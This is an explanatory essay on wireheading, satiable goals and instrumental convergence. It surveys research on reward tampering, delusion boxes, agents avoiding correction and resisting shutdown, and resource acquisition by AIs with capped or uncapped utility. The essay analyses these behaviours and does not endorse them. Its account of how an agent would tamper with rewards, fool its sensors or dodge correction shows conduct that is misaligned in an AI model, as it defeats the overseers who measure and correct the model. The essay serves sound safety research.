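# Wireheading and satiable goals: would an AI stop once its objective is met?

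## The argument that a satisfied AI would stop

Wireheading occurs when an AI system gives itself high reward directly instead of doing the task its designers meant the reward to measure. A satiable goal is one that a system can meet in full, after which more resources add nothing. People discuss the two together because each seems to limit what a very capable AI would do. Much of the worry about such an AI comes from the expectation that it would keep acquiring resources, computing power or control over its surroundings indefinitely. An AI that had fully achieved its goal might have no reason to acquire more, so some people conclude that it would stop.

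Newcomers often conclude that a satisfied AI would stop from a well-known story about paperclips. Designers build an AI that is rewarded for each paperclip it produces by adding one to a number in its memory. The AI becomes vastly more intelligent and turns the whole world, people included, into paperclips to raise the number as far as possible. *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a forum post by someone who claims no expertise in the field, asks why a superintelligent agent (one far more capable than any human) would not just raise the number itself. Editing the number is quicker and surer than turning the world into paperclips, and an AI that can rewrite its own code could presumably do it. The post's author expects that advanced AIs would soon "brick" themselves in this way, ignoring commands and losing interest in everything else. Safeguards around the number would only delay this,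 since a more intelligent agent gets past them more easily.

The author also supposes that people who work on AI safety must have already thought of this and discarded it. They have certainly thought of it, but the question combines several claims, and a person can reject one without rejecting the others.

### Agents, rewards and goals

An agent is a system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve some goal. This definition applies however the system is built and whether or not it feels anything. Saying that an agent "wants" paperclips means only that it chooses actions it expects to produce paperclips.

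A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since most actions could turn out in more than one way, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

A maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility. For an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips in existence, a coin flip between ten new paperclips and none is worth as much as five new paperclips.

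Reward is different from utility, though the forum post's version of the story treats them as the same. A utility function ranks whole outcomes, while a reward is a number that a learning system receives as a measure of how well it is doing. The number reaches the system through hardware and software called the reward channel. For example, a camera films the paperclips, a program counts them, and the count is stored in the system's memory. The reward is itself part of the world, and an agent may or may not care about it.

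The computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrated the difference with a chess-playing robot in a 2008 talk, the transcript of which was published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). A register inside the robot records how many games it has won. If the robot's utility function is to make that register as large as possible, some part of the program may discover that it can increment the register without playing chess. If the utility function instead refers to actual games won, incrementing the register doesn't increase the robot's utility. The paperclip story has the same two versions. The AI's goal is to increase its number in the forum post and to make paperclips in the usual philosophical version.

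A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants because it helps with something else. Very different final goals can call for the same instrumental ones. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare this to drivers, almost all of whom have to stop for fuel wherever they are going.

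In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The chess robot, for example, can't win games while it is off, so it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to unplug it. Copies of itself on other machines would make it harder to stop, and more computing power would improve its play. Its goal of winning at chess therefore gives it reasons to survive and acquire computers, even though nobody gave it those goals.

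The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form and its name, the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that some instrumental goals raise an agent's chance of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the thesis to a much larger audience. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for these goals because it suggests an urge. He points out that people file tax returns for instrumental reasons, but nobody says they have a drive to do so.

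The thesis concerns what is likely for many agents and many goals, and it allows exceptions. Later researchers have used formal models to test how widely it holds. Anyone who argues that a satisfied AI would stop is in effect claiming a very large exception. Bostrom considered a version of this argument and rejected it. He grants that one might expect a superintelligence without rivals to want only modest resources, perhaps enough computing power to run its own mind and a virtual reality, but he calls that expectation "entirely unwarranted".

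### Where the word wireheading comes from

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments on rats. In 1953 the psychologist James Olds was a postdoctoral student in Donald Hebb's group at McGill University in Montreal, according to *On 'modified human agents'*, a history of American neuroscience in that period. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds (1970) recalls putting a rat with an electrode in its brain into a box about three feet square and using a hand switch to deliver half a second of current each time it entered one corner. The rat wandered off after the first pulse and came back, returned sooner after the second, and stayed in the corner after the third.

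Olds and Peter Milner then placed each rat in a small box with a large lever that sent current to its own brain, and reported the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954). When the lever did nothing, a rat pressed it by accident about 25 times in the first hour and five or fewer times an hour after that (Olds, 1958, *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*). With the current on, rats pressed it 200 or more times in the first hour, and up to 7,000 times for some electrode positions. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate.

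The rats would also cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach the lever that delivered the current, and they tolerated four times as much shock as a hungry rat will bear for food. In another experiment, the rats could eat for only 45 minutes a day. When Olds and his colleagues offered them brain stimulation during that time, the rats almost stopped eating, and Olds writes that they would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in.

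In retellings, the rats often die. According to AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to beginners, some pressed the lever until they died of hunger or thirst. The historian Thomas Moynihan and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who traced the story in The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021), write that no rats died in the original experiments of the 1950s, though a 1971 study seemed to show self-starvation. They also note that neuroscientists now doubt whether the rats felt pleasure, because the current may have produced craving without enjoyment.

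Larry Niven coined "wirehead" in his 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy" to describe a person who runs current into the pleasure centre of the brain and neglects everything else. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro described wireheading as something many people feared in AI, and he compared the robot that increments its own register to a rat pressing a lever to stimulate its pleasure centre.

*Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of research on brain stimulation and depression, describes an animal that works energetically for the next burst of current, the mirror image of a listless depressed patient. The argument for stopping is probably attractive in good part because the comparison suggests a creature lost in bliss instead. Olds tested whether reward on demand brought satiety and found that it depended on where the electrode sat. A rat with an electrode in the septal area of the forebrain pressed 1,000 times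 when it had one hour a day, and only about 1,000 times in total when it had all 24. It seemed to have had enough. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, deeper in the brain, did not slow down and went on for as long as their bodies allowed. Rats are weak evidence about software, but the original wireheads show that unlimited reward does not always bring contentment.

### The argument step by step

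The argument can start from an AI that tampers with its reward, or from one whose goal has a natural end and can be met without tampering. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, gives oxygen as an example of such a goal. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, yet hardly anybody keeps a growing stockpile of oxygen canisters at home. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI's goals taken together would be like that, but many people who hear the argument find it natural to think they might be. The argument from both starting points runs as follows.

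1. A capable AI can make its objective trivially easy to meet, or it has a goal that it can meet in full.
2. It would do so.
3. Once it has met the objective, nothing more is worth doing.
4. So it would stop or shut itself down, and would not expand.

The argument depends on a loose sense of "objective" that covers both a reward number and a state of the world, such as a finished batch of paperclips.

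The first premise of the tampering argument is that the AI could tamper with its reward. Rewards travel through hardware and software, and a system able to outwit the human species could presumably alter its own memory. *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion post on Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises the book as saying that an AI with the goal of maximising a reward signal might just manipulate the signal. However, reaching a particular number is not quite the same as meeting the objective. AISafety.info describes an AI that sets its reward to the maximum value, which assumes that there is a maximum. In the forum post, the AI increments its number in a loop that has no last step. If more is always better and the number has no ceiling, the AI never meets the objective.

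The second premise is that an AI able to satisfy its goal or tamper would be motivated to do so. For an AI with a satiable goal, this is almost trivially true, since an agent pursues its goals. For an AI that could tamper, it depends on which of Omohundro's two robots the AI resembles. The robot that wants a large value in its register would tamper as soon as it could, while the one that wants to win games would have no reason to, even if it saw exactly how. This leaves two large questions: which kind of AI modern training methods are more likely to produce, and which parts of its own machinery an AI might alter.

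The argument depends most on its third premise, that nothing more is worth doing once the objective is met. An objective met today may not stay met, because someone could reset the reward number or melt down the paperclips. Whether the premise is true therefore depends on whether the objective covers only the present moment or the future as well, and on how sure the agent is that it has succeeded. A defender of the argument has to say that the AI's goal leaves no such risk or uncertainty, or that the AI would not care about them.

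The argument also needs a further assumption to conclude that a satisfied AI would do nothing, perhaps that inaction is the default or that acting slightly lowers the agent's utility. If no action can improve on what the agent has, then every action has the same expected utility under the formula above. A maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility, and that rule does not favour rest when all the actions tie.

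### Four things that stopping could mean

The conclusion also fails to distinguish between several outcomes. Suppose a paperclip-making AI has raised its own reward to the maximum, or has finished an order for a fixed number of clips.

An AI that raises its reward by tampering might stop in the middle of a task. It would no longer need the factory it was building, so it could abandon the work with the machines still running. This problem arises only with tampering, because an AI that stops when it meets a satiable goal has finished the job.

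A satisfied AI might idle, staying switched on but taking no further action. The bricked AI in the forum post is roughly in this state. An idle agent keeps its goals and abilities, so it can act again when something changes, such as when a technician arrives to repair the reward channel.

Seeking shutdown is different again, because the agent has to act to achieve it. An agent that prefers to be off will try to end its own program or get people to end it. If its operators want to keep it running, they and the agent are in conflict.

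Finally, the AI might remain active without expanding. Olds's rats with hypothalamic electrodes are a fair model, because they pressed the lever thousands of times and never accumulated anything. Such an AI might rewrite its reward number every second, or keep recounting its finished paperclips, using the same computers and the same supply of electricity year after year. This fits the argument's conclusion only in part, because the AI would not expand but would not have stopped either.

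None of the four outcomes guarantees that such an AI would be harmless. An AI running a power grid would do damage by halting. The amount needed to satisfy an AI may also be enormous. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI content with a single solar system would still begin by gathering resources on Earth, and could make the planet uninhabitable before it was content. According to AISafety.info, wireheading could be benign if the AI just stopped doing anything, but would be a problem if a powerful AI acted to make sure that nobody could interrupt it. Moynihan and Sandberg add that an AI, unlike a human addict, need not be in a stupor while it enjoys its reward, so it could use all of its intelligence to protect the supply.

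## What makes a goal satiable

A goal can have an upper limit on utility and still give an agent endless reasons to act. The agent may approach the limit without ever reaching it, or reach it only after using up a galaxy's resources. Four properties are easy to confuse: a limit on utility, a maximum the agent can reach, a maximum it can reach with few resources, and a maximum it can be certain of having reached.

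### Ceilings and whether an agent can reach them

A goal has bounded utility if its utility can never exceed some fixed number. The utility may keep getting closer to that number without ever reaching it, like a runner who covers half the remaining distance each minute.

A goal is satiable, strictly speaking, if the agent can bring about an outcome with the highest possible utility. It isn't enough for such an outcome to be conceivable. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) imagines an AI that wants AIs elsewhere in the universe to build a "cookie", a small token object such as a particular one-megabyte data file. If the AI's utility is the fraction of those distant AIs that build a cookie, the maximum is 1, and each cookie takes almost no resources to build. But the AI can't reach the maximum by itself, because other AIs have to build most of the cookies.

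A goal is cheaply satisfied if an agent can meet it, or very nearly meet it, with few resources. Because very nearly meeting it is enough, a cheaply satisfied goal need not be satiable in the strict sense. For safety, the natural standard for "few" is what people could hand over without harm. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to assign its work a high score. Developers can provide that with almost no resources. But a very similar preference can take many more resources to satisfy. If the AI wants only those rewards that would bring it power in the long run, a high score alone won't satisfy it.

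The last property is certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is to paint a particular car red. A tin of paint is enough, but the AI could still use more energy to make sure that the car was red. Suppose its utility is 1 if the car is red and 0 if it isn't. An AI that is 99.9999% confident has an expected utility of 0.999999, so further checking is still worth a little to it. Its expected utility reaches 1 only if it can rule out every doubt.

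### Three agents and a solar system

Three utility functions illustrate the difference between these properties. Let R be the resources an agent controls, measured in solar systems' worth. The linear agent values every solar system equally, the tapering agent values each additional one less than the one before, and the capped agent places no value on resources beyond the first.

| Agent | Utility function | R = 1 | R = 2 | R = 10 |
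|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | u = R | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Tapering | u = 1 − e^(−R) | 0.632 | 0.865 | 0.99995 |
| Capped | u = min(R, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table shows how each agent's utility changes along its row, but numbers in different rows can't be compared. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a thousand would change none of its choices, so a utility of 1 doesn't make the capped agent "happier" than the tapering agent at 0.632.

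The tapering agent has bounded utility but isn't satiable. Its utility never quite reaches 1, so it would accept an eleventh solar system if it were free and carried no risk. The capped agent is satiable. Once it has one solar system, it is indifferent to the offer and might either accept or refuse it.

The agents differ more sharply in which gambles they accept. Suppose each holds one solar system and can stake it on a coin flip, winning a prize or losing everything. The linear agent accepts if the prize would leave it with more than two solar systems. The tapering agent refuses no matter how large the prize is. Its utility after a win is always below 1, so the flip's expected utility is below 0.5, which is less than the 0.632 it already has. The capped agent also refuses, because the flip's expected utility is at most 0.5 and it already has 1.

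More generally, a tapering agent that holds R will never accept more than an e^(−R) chance of losing everything, even if the prize is the whole universe. That limit is about 37% when R = 1, 14% when R = 2, and 1 in 22,000 when R = 10. The agent always wants more, but it becomes less willing to risk what it has as R grows.

This caution depends on how much the agent already has. Suppose each agent holds only a hundredth of a solar system and can stake it on a 1-in-50 chance of winning ten solar systems. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.2 for the linear agent and about 0.02 for each of the others, while keeping what they have gives each a utility of about 0.01. All three therefore accept, despite a 98% chance of losing everything. Any AI that people build will start with far less than a hundredth of a solar system. If its goal needs resources on this scale, a ceiling on its utility won't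 make it careful at the start.

### Measuring satiation by the gambles an agent refuses

Bostrom describes goals as more or less "resource-satiable" and explains the term with a gamble. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft about how humanity might relate to other powerful civilisations, Bostrom (2024) writes that human values seem quite resource-satiable, in that people would much rather be sure of one galaxy to use for their goals than have a 1% chance of a hundred. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) make a similar comparison about power in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They suggest that most people would rather be certain of having power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and otherwise none.

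Bostrom contrasts this with hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. On that theory, he points out, one more happy mind adds the same value whether ten happy minds already exist or ten billion. Like the linear agent, a strict hedonistic utilitarian would therefore be indifferent between the sure galaxy and the 1% chance of a hundred, if each galaxy could support the same number of happy minds.

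Bostrom's test is looser than the definition of a satiable goal above. The tapering agent passes it without being satiable, and some agents pass it even though their utility has no upper limit. For example, an agent whose utility is the square root of the number of galaxies it controls values the sure galaxy at 1 and the gamble at only 0.1, so it strongly prefers the sure galaxy. But it would give that galaxy up for a 1% chance of more than 10,000. Refusing one gamble shows only that an agent's returns diminish over that range, not that they ever reach zero.

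Redwood Research proposes a way to measure satiation. Developers would look for an outcome that an AI values about as much as a 99% chance of the thing it most wants among those they could cheaply provide, with a neutral outcome otherwise. An AI that is certain to receive this outcome is 99% satiated. By the same measure, if there were no limit on the size of the prize, the tapering agent would be 63% satiated with one solar system and 99% satiated with about 4.6. However, the essay's procedure leaves out anything developers couldn't cheaply provide, so an AI that also wanted a galaxy could still be rated 99% satiated.

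### Adding one insatiable preference

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that many of an AI's preferences may be satiable, but they argue that an AI would probably have many preferences and that one insatiable preference makes the whole set insatiable. People almost always have enough oxygen, yet most would still take an easy opportunity to become much richer or to improve the world. Similarly, an AI might mostly satisfy its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant. If one preference remained unsatisfied, the AI would prefer to spend the rest of the universe's resources on that.

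The argument's arithmetic is correct if the AI sums its preferences. Once the satiable preferences are fully met, they contribute a constant, and anything that serves the insatiable one still raises the total. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one will be hard or impossible to satisfy fully. As a made-up example, if an AI had 50 preferences and each had an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance of at least one being insatiable would be about 92%.

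The argument establishes that the AI would want more. How much it would risk or pay to get more is a separate matter, which depends on how the preferences are weighted. Consider an agent whose utility is 99.9% capped at one solar system and 0.1% uncapped:

u = 0.999 × min(R, 1) + 0.001 × R

The agent's utility is 1 with one solar system. A second would raise it to 1.001, so the agent takes it if doing so has no downside, but won't accept more than about a 0.1% chance of losing everything to get it. It will accept a risk of about 0.9% to get ten in total. So far the agent looks almost as careful as the capped one.

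The agent stops looking careful as the prizes grow. It takes a coin flip once the prize exceeds 1,001 solar systems, and Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that a technologically mature civilisation could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars. If each star counts as a solar system, then at the lower figure the agent would stake everything it had on any chance better than about one in 10^15 of getting them all. It would do so because the uncapped part of its utility, although weighted at only 0.1%, applies to an enormous quantity.

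The phrase "0.1% uncapped" can also mean something quite different. Suppose the small part depends on the fraction of all reachable solar systems that the agent controls:

u = 0.999 × min(R, 1) + 0.001 × (R ÷ number of reachable solar systems)

Now suppose everything beyond the first solar system is worth 0.001 in total. This agent also wants every star it can get. But to gain all the others, it would accept at most a 0.1% chance of losing its first solar system, or give up at most about a thousandth of it. To gain a single galaxy of 10^11 stars, it would accept a risk of only about one in ten billion.

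Both agents fit Yudkowsky and Soares's description, and both would expand if they could do so without sacrifice or risk. They differ when an attempt might fail. Even the second agent would go ahead if it were confident of defeating all opposition. But if each agent already had its first solar system's worth and saw a 5% chance of losing it, the second would hold back and the first might well attack. The sum-of-preferences argument is therefore strongest for an overwhelmingly powerful AI, which is the kind Yudkowsky and Soares mostly have in mind, and weaker for one that people could still stop.

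Redwood Research considers an AI that is 90% cheaply satisfied and 10% ambitious, meaning that a tenth of its motivation is towards a goal that developers can't cheaply grant. Once the AI has everything they can cheaply grant, only the ambition guides its remaining choices, so it becomes in effect 100% ambitious. The essay adds that the satisfied preferences still give the AI a strong reason to avoid being caught. Similarly, the capped part of the formulas above doesn't affect a choice between safe options, because it is the same for all of them, but it counts heavily against any option that might lose the agent what it has. This deterrent works only if failure would take away those rewards.

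Preferences don't have to add up, either. Bostrom proposes a way to combine an unbounded goal, U1, with a bounded one, U2, that runs from 0 to 1. Leaving out a tiny extra term, and assuming that U1 isn't negative, the formula is:

U = U1 × (1 + γ × U2)

Here γ sets how much the bounded goal matters. In Bostrom's example, an AI that wants paperclips controls 10^11 galaxies, γ is 0.1, and U2 is the fraction of distant AIs that build a cookie. Raising that fraction from zero to 1% multiplies the AI's total utility by 1.001, so the AI would give up about 0.1% of its galaxies for it, or a hundred million. (Bostrom gives a billion, which is ten times what his formula implies.) The bounded preference keeps its influence as the unbounded one grows, whereas in a sum it would matter less and less, because here it scales the value of everything else.

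A small preference might also benefit people. Bostrom and colleagues describe a social planner who mostly wants to give consumers what they like, including meat, but cares a little about animal welfare. In a poor society, the planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. In a sufficiently rich society, the planner restricts it, however slight the concern for animals. By the same reasoning, an AI with the resources of many galaxies and a very slight wish to leave people alone could do so with little loss to its other goals.

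Yudkowsky and Soares agree that sparing humanity would take only a small share of such an AI's resources, but the AI would still need a reason to do it. They note that many people care about chimpanzees and work to protect them, yet chimpanzees are endangered because people also want land and wood. A defender of the planner example could answer that humanity isn't yet rich enough for a slight concern to be decisive. But greater wealth wouldn't lead an AI to spare people if it had no concern for them at all.

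In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call the argument from adding up preferences a simplification of something harder to convey. They think that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than pushing it a little, but not too much, and never building anything that would push harder. They expect training to produce at most superficial restraint, which would not survive as an AI became superintelligent. This is a prediction about how minds develop, so analyzing utility functions can neither confirm nor refute it. Designing a perfectly capped utility function on paper therefore answers only the simplified version of their argument.

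### Goals limited in time or place

Designers might try to make a goal satiable by restricting where or when outcomes count. Bostrom suggests that the AI that wants cookies could care only about cookies made within a "catchment area", such as a fixed region of space and time. But he notes that programmers would have to define this region in terms the AI could use and choose its size without knowing how common other AIs are. He thinks it may be better to count only some fixed number of the nearest AIs.

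Whether a limit lets an AI satisfy its goal with few resources depends on what it limits. An AI that wants one warehouse full of paperclips needs few resources because the building holds only so many. An AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible before midnight on Friday has no cap on the number of digits. Every computer on Earth would help it, and the deadline gives it a reason to hurry. Even if a goal counts only the results in one place, the agent can still act elsewhere to produce them.

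A limit that covers a single task can be more useful. Redwood Research discusses an AI that cares only about its reward in the current episode (one self-contained task). Developers could satisfy this AI in each new episode, and nothing that happened afterward would matter to it. An AI that wanted people to store its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) permanently would have the same preference in every task, and no single task would satisfy that preference.

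Capping what an agent can receive at each moment doesn't cap the total. If an agent gets at most 1 unit of reward per second and cares equally about every second of an endless future, its possible total is unlimited. A discount factor changes this. The factor is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the agent values reward one step later compared with now. With a discount factor of γ (unrelated to the γ in Bostrom's formula), the most that the agent can expect is:

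1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and steps of one second, the ceiling is 100, and more than 99% of it comes from the first 500 seconds. But an agent that discounts from the present moment will weight the next 500 seconds just as heavily when it reaches them. It is therefore never satiated, even though its utility is bounded at every moment.

Discounting from a fixed date would avoid that, but if the discounting extends to times before the date, the earlier an outcome occurs, the more it counts. Bostrom warns that an AI with a substantial annual discount rate could become obsessed with very unlikely scenarios in which it could achieve its goals extremely early in the history of the universe.

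### Satisfied only by a galaxy

Even a fully satiable goal may have a threshold so high that it makes no practical difference. Suppose an AI's utility rises in a straight line until it controls 10^11 solar systems, roughly a galaxy's worth, and then stops:

u = min(R ÷ 10^11, 1)

This AI has a cap it could in principle reach. The cap is even modest, since a galaxy of that size has at most a ten-millionth of the reachable stars. But below the cap, the AI makes exactly the same choices as the linear agent. If it had one solar system, it would risk it on a coin flip to win anything more than two. No experiment on Earth could distinguish the two agents by offering them real resources, because every possible prize would fall far short of the cap.

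Even if an AI wanted only one galaxy, people might not get to keep the rest of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the AI might see humanity as a competitor for that galaxy, and its expansion would begin on Earth anyway. An AI satisfied by the output of one power station would be different, because people could build one for it.

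## When an AI would tamper with its own reward

The tampering version of the argument for stopping assumes that an AI could easily make its reward very high and that it would choose to. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) largely accept the first assumption. Designers might isolate or encrypt the machinery that produces reward, but a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences. They therefore focus on whether an agent would have any reason to tamper. That depends on what the agent's goal refers to, which can differ between two agents with the same reward function.

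### Ways to tamper with a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it according to the results of its actions. The reward usually comes from a reward function, a program that takes in information about the world and outputs a number. Sensors supply the information, and people often give feedback that trains or corrects the function. The system could interfere with the sensors, the feedback or the function itself.

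To change its reward function, an agent needs access to the program that computes the reward or to that program's output. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score.

An agent can also tamper with the inputs to its reward function instead of the function itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. The reward function still works as designed, but its position input is false.

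An agent whose reward function is trained on feedback can influence that feedback. In another of the paper's hypothetical cases, an agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and learns to write its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. A much simpler option would be to avoid the person who would correct it.

Tampering is narrower than reward hacking. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) explains that in ordinary reward hacking the measurement works as designed but captures the designers' intention badly, whereas wireheading interferes with the measurement. The two can be hard to tell apart. One robotic gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it seemed to have grasped the object. This well-known case of reward hacking also looks a lot like changing the inputs.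 Everitt and colleagues draw the line according to what the designers expected to vary. Designers expect a robot to change what its camera shows by turning its head, but not by taping a picture to the lens.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

Suppose a factory AI earns 1 unit of reward for each paperclip. It can make 100 clips a day for ten days, or it can rewrite its reward function to pay a million units a day and shut the factory. An agent that wants future reward as such adds up whatever it will actually receive:

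value of a plan = sum over future times of (reward paid by the function in place at that time)

By this measure, rewriting the function is worth 10 million and making clips is worth 1,000. An agent that judges futures by its current reward function uses a different sum:

value of a plan = sum over future times of (reward that today's function would pay)

The current reward function counts clips. Making them still scores 1,000, but rewriting the function scores zero because the factory would then make no clips. The agent may know that the new function would give it a reward in the millions, but that doesn't affect its choice.

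Everitt and colleagues call this design current-reward-function optimisation. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. To compare it with the alternatives, they describe a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares switch the reward for a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. An optimal agent whose objective is future reward sets both rewards to +1 and then collects all the rocks and diamonds.

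An agent that judges plans by its current reward function leaves the switches alone, so it doesn't wirehead. Whether it avoids the user depends on how it plans. If it takes into account that a correction would change its later actions, it avoids the user and collects rocks. This protects a mistaken goal, much as Omohundro predicted AIs would. If it instead plans as though it will always act on its current function, it has no reason to avoid the user. It passes the user's square, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

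These results hold only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions and rewards states of the world, not facts about the function itself. If other agents could read the function, for example, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

Judging futures by the current reward function also doesn't stop an agent from tampering with the function's inputs. If the current function rewards the clips that a camera appears to show, a future full of photographs of clips scores very well. In a variant of the grid world, the agent can stick fake diamonds over parts of its own view, and it earns the most reward by covering the whole view with them.

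### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which kinds of agent would fool their own senses. They imagined a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that replaces the agent's observations with whatever the agent programs it to show. They considered four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, that differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future.

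| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes, between 0 and 1 | Sets the observed reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal once, as early as possible, judged by its observations | Shows itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
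| Knowledge-seeking | Learning as much as it can about its environment | Avoids using it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent may not be sure at first that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects from honest work. Trying the box is worth at least P. Honest work is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes that it would earn the full reward of 1 if there were no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1 ÷ (2 − r), if not sooner. If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the threshold is two-thirds. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that confident.

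The goal-seeking agent has a satiable goal, since it can reach the goal only once and then has nothing more to gain. It cheats too, because it judges success by what it observes. Its utility halves with every step of delay, so even an unlikely shortcut can be worth trying. If faking success took 3 steps and achieving it honestly took 10, the agent would try the shortcut once it believed there was more than a 1 in 128 chance that the shortcut existed.

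The box is of little use to the knowledge-seeking agent because it can show only what the agent has programmed it to show. The agent learns nothing from it about the outside world.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents that use the box replace their observations of the world and so blind themselves. The reinforcement-learning agent has to replace only its reward, so its other observations can stay accurate, and it loses none of its ability to reason. The agent that most resembles Olds's rats is therefore a poor match for the picture of a wireheaded AI lost in bliss. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment could destroy or alter this agent, it would behave as if its only task were to survive.

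### Utility computed from a model of the world

The agents that use the box all have utility functions that depend only on observations. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the environment in that model. Hibbard illustrates this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and watching a film changes what he sees without changing that belief.

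Hibbard's main worked example amounts to a guessing game with three switches. The agent sees two of them and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the state of the third. The hidden switch copies one of the visible ones a step later, so an agent that keeps watching can always guess right. The agent can also overwrite its own view of the switches, which is the equivalent of the delusion box. If it did, it would have to work out their states from memory. The switches follow a regular pattern, but each step carries a 1% chance of a random flip that disrupts it. The agent's guesses would gradually become no better than a coin toss, and it can foresee this using its model. Hibbard proves that the agent does not overwrite its view.

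The agent protects its senses because it needs accurate information to get what it values. Hibbard notes that this reason disappears in a fully predictable environment, where an agent with an accurate model gains nothing by observing. The designers also have to describe what the agent should value before it has learned its model, and the description may not match anything in the model. To keep a certain John Smith healthy, for example, the agent has to recognise both John Smith and health. Hibbard acknowledges that the paper demonstrates the remedy in two examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

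Everitt and Hutter, in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gave a similar proof for utility functions that depend on the state of the world apart from any self-delusion. But they warned that some utility functions could assign high utility to self-delusion itself, so basing utility on states does not guarantee that an agent will avoid wireheading. An agent that is still learning what to value can also cheat by shifting the evidence towards a goal that is easier to satisfy.

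If a separate reward function takes the agent's beliefs as input, it has to interpret them correctly. Everitt and colleagues point out that one model might encode 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour.

Hibbard's remedy needs an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) replied that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems than wireheading, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair. That is a fair reply about the agent's survival, but it doesn't help designers who have an agent with a good model and can't specify which part of the model it should care about.

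### Whether reward can tell an agent what counts

Designers often use reward to teach an agent what they can't specify. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent can't tell from reward alone what the reward is for. A large reward might mean that the world is in a good state. It might also mean that the designers were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this second interpretation.

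An article in The Conversation explains the argument with a magic box whose display rates the state of the world from 0 to 1. A camera shows the number to an agent, which chooses actions to make the number as high as possible. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced: its reward matches the number on the box, or its reward matches the number the camera sees. If the agent starts out 99% confident in the box hypothesis, it will still be 99% confident after a million ordinary observations, because both hypotheses predict them equally well.

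The agent can test the hypotheses by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then equals the number on the paper. That refutes the box hypothesis, and from then on the agent tries to maximise the number its camera reads.

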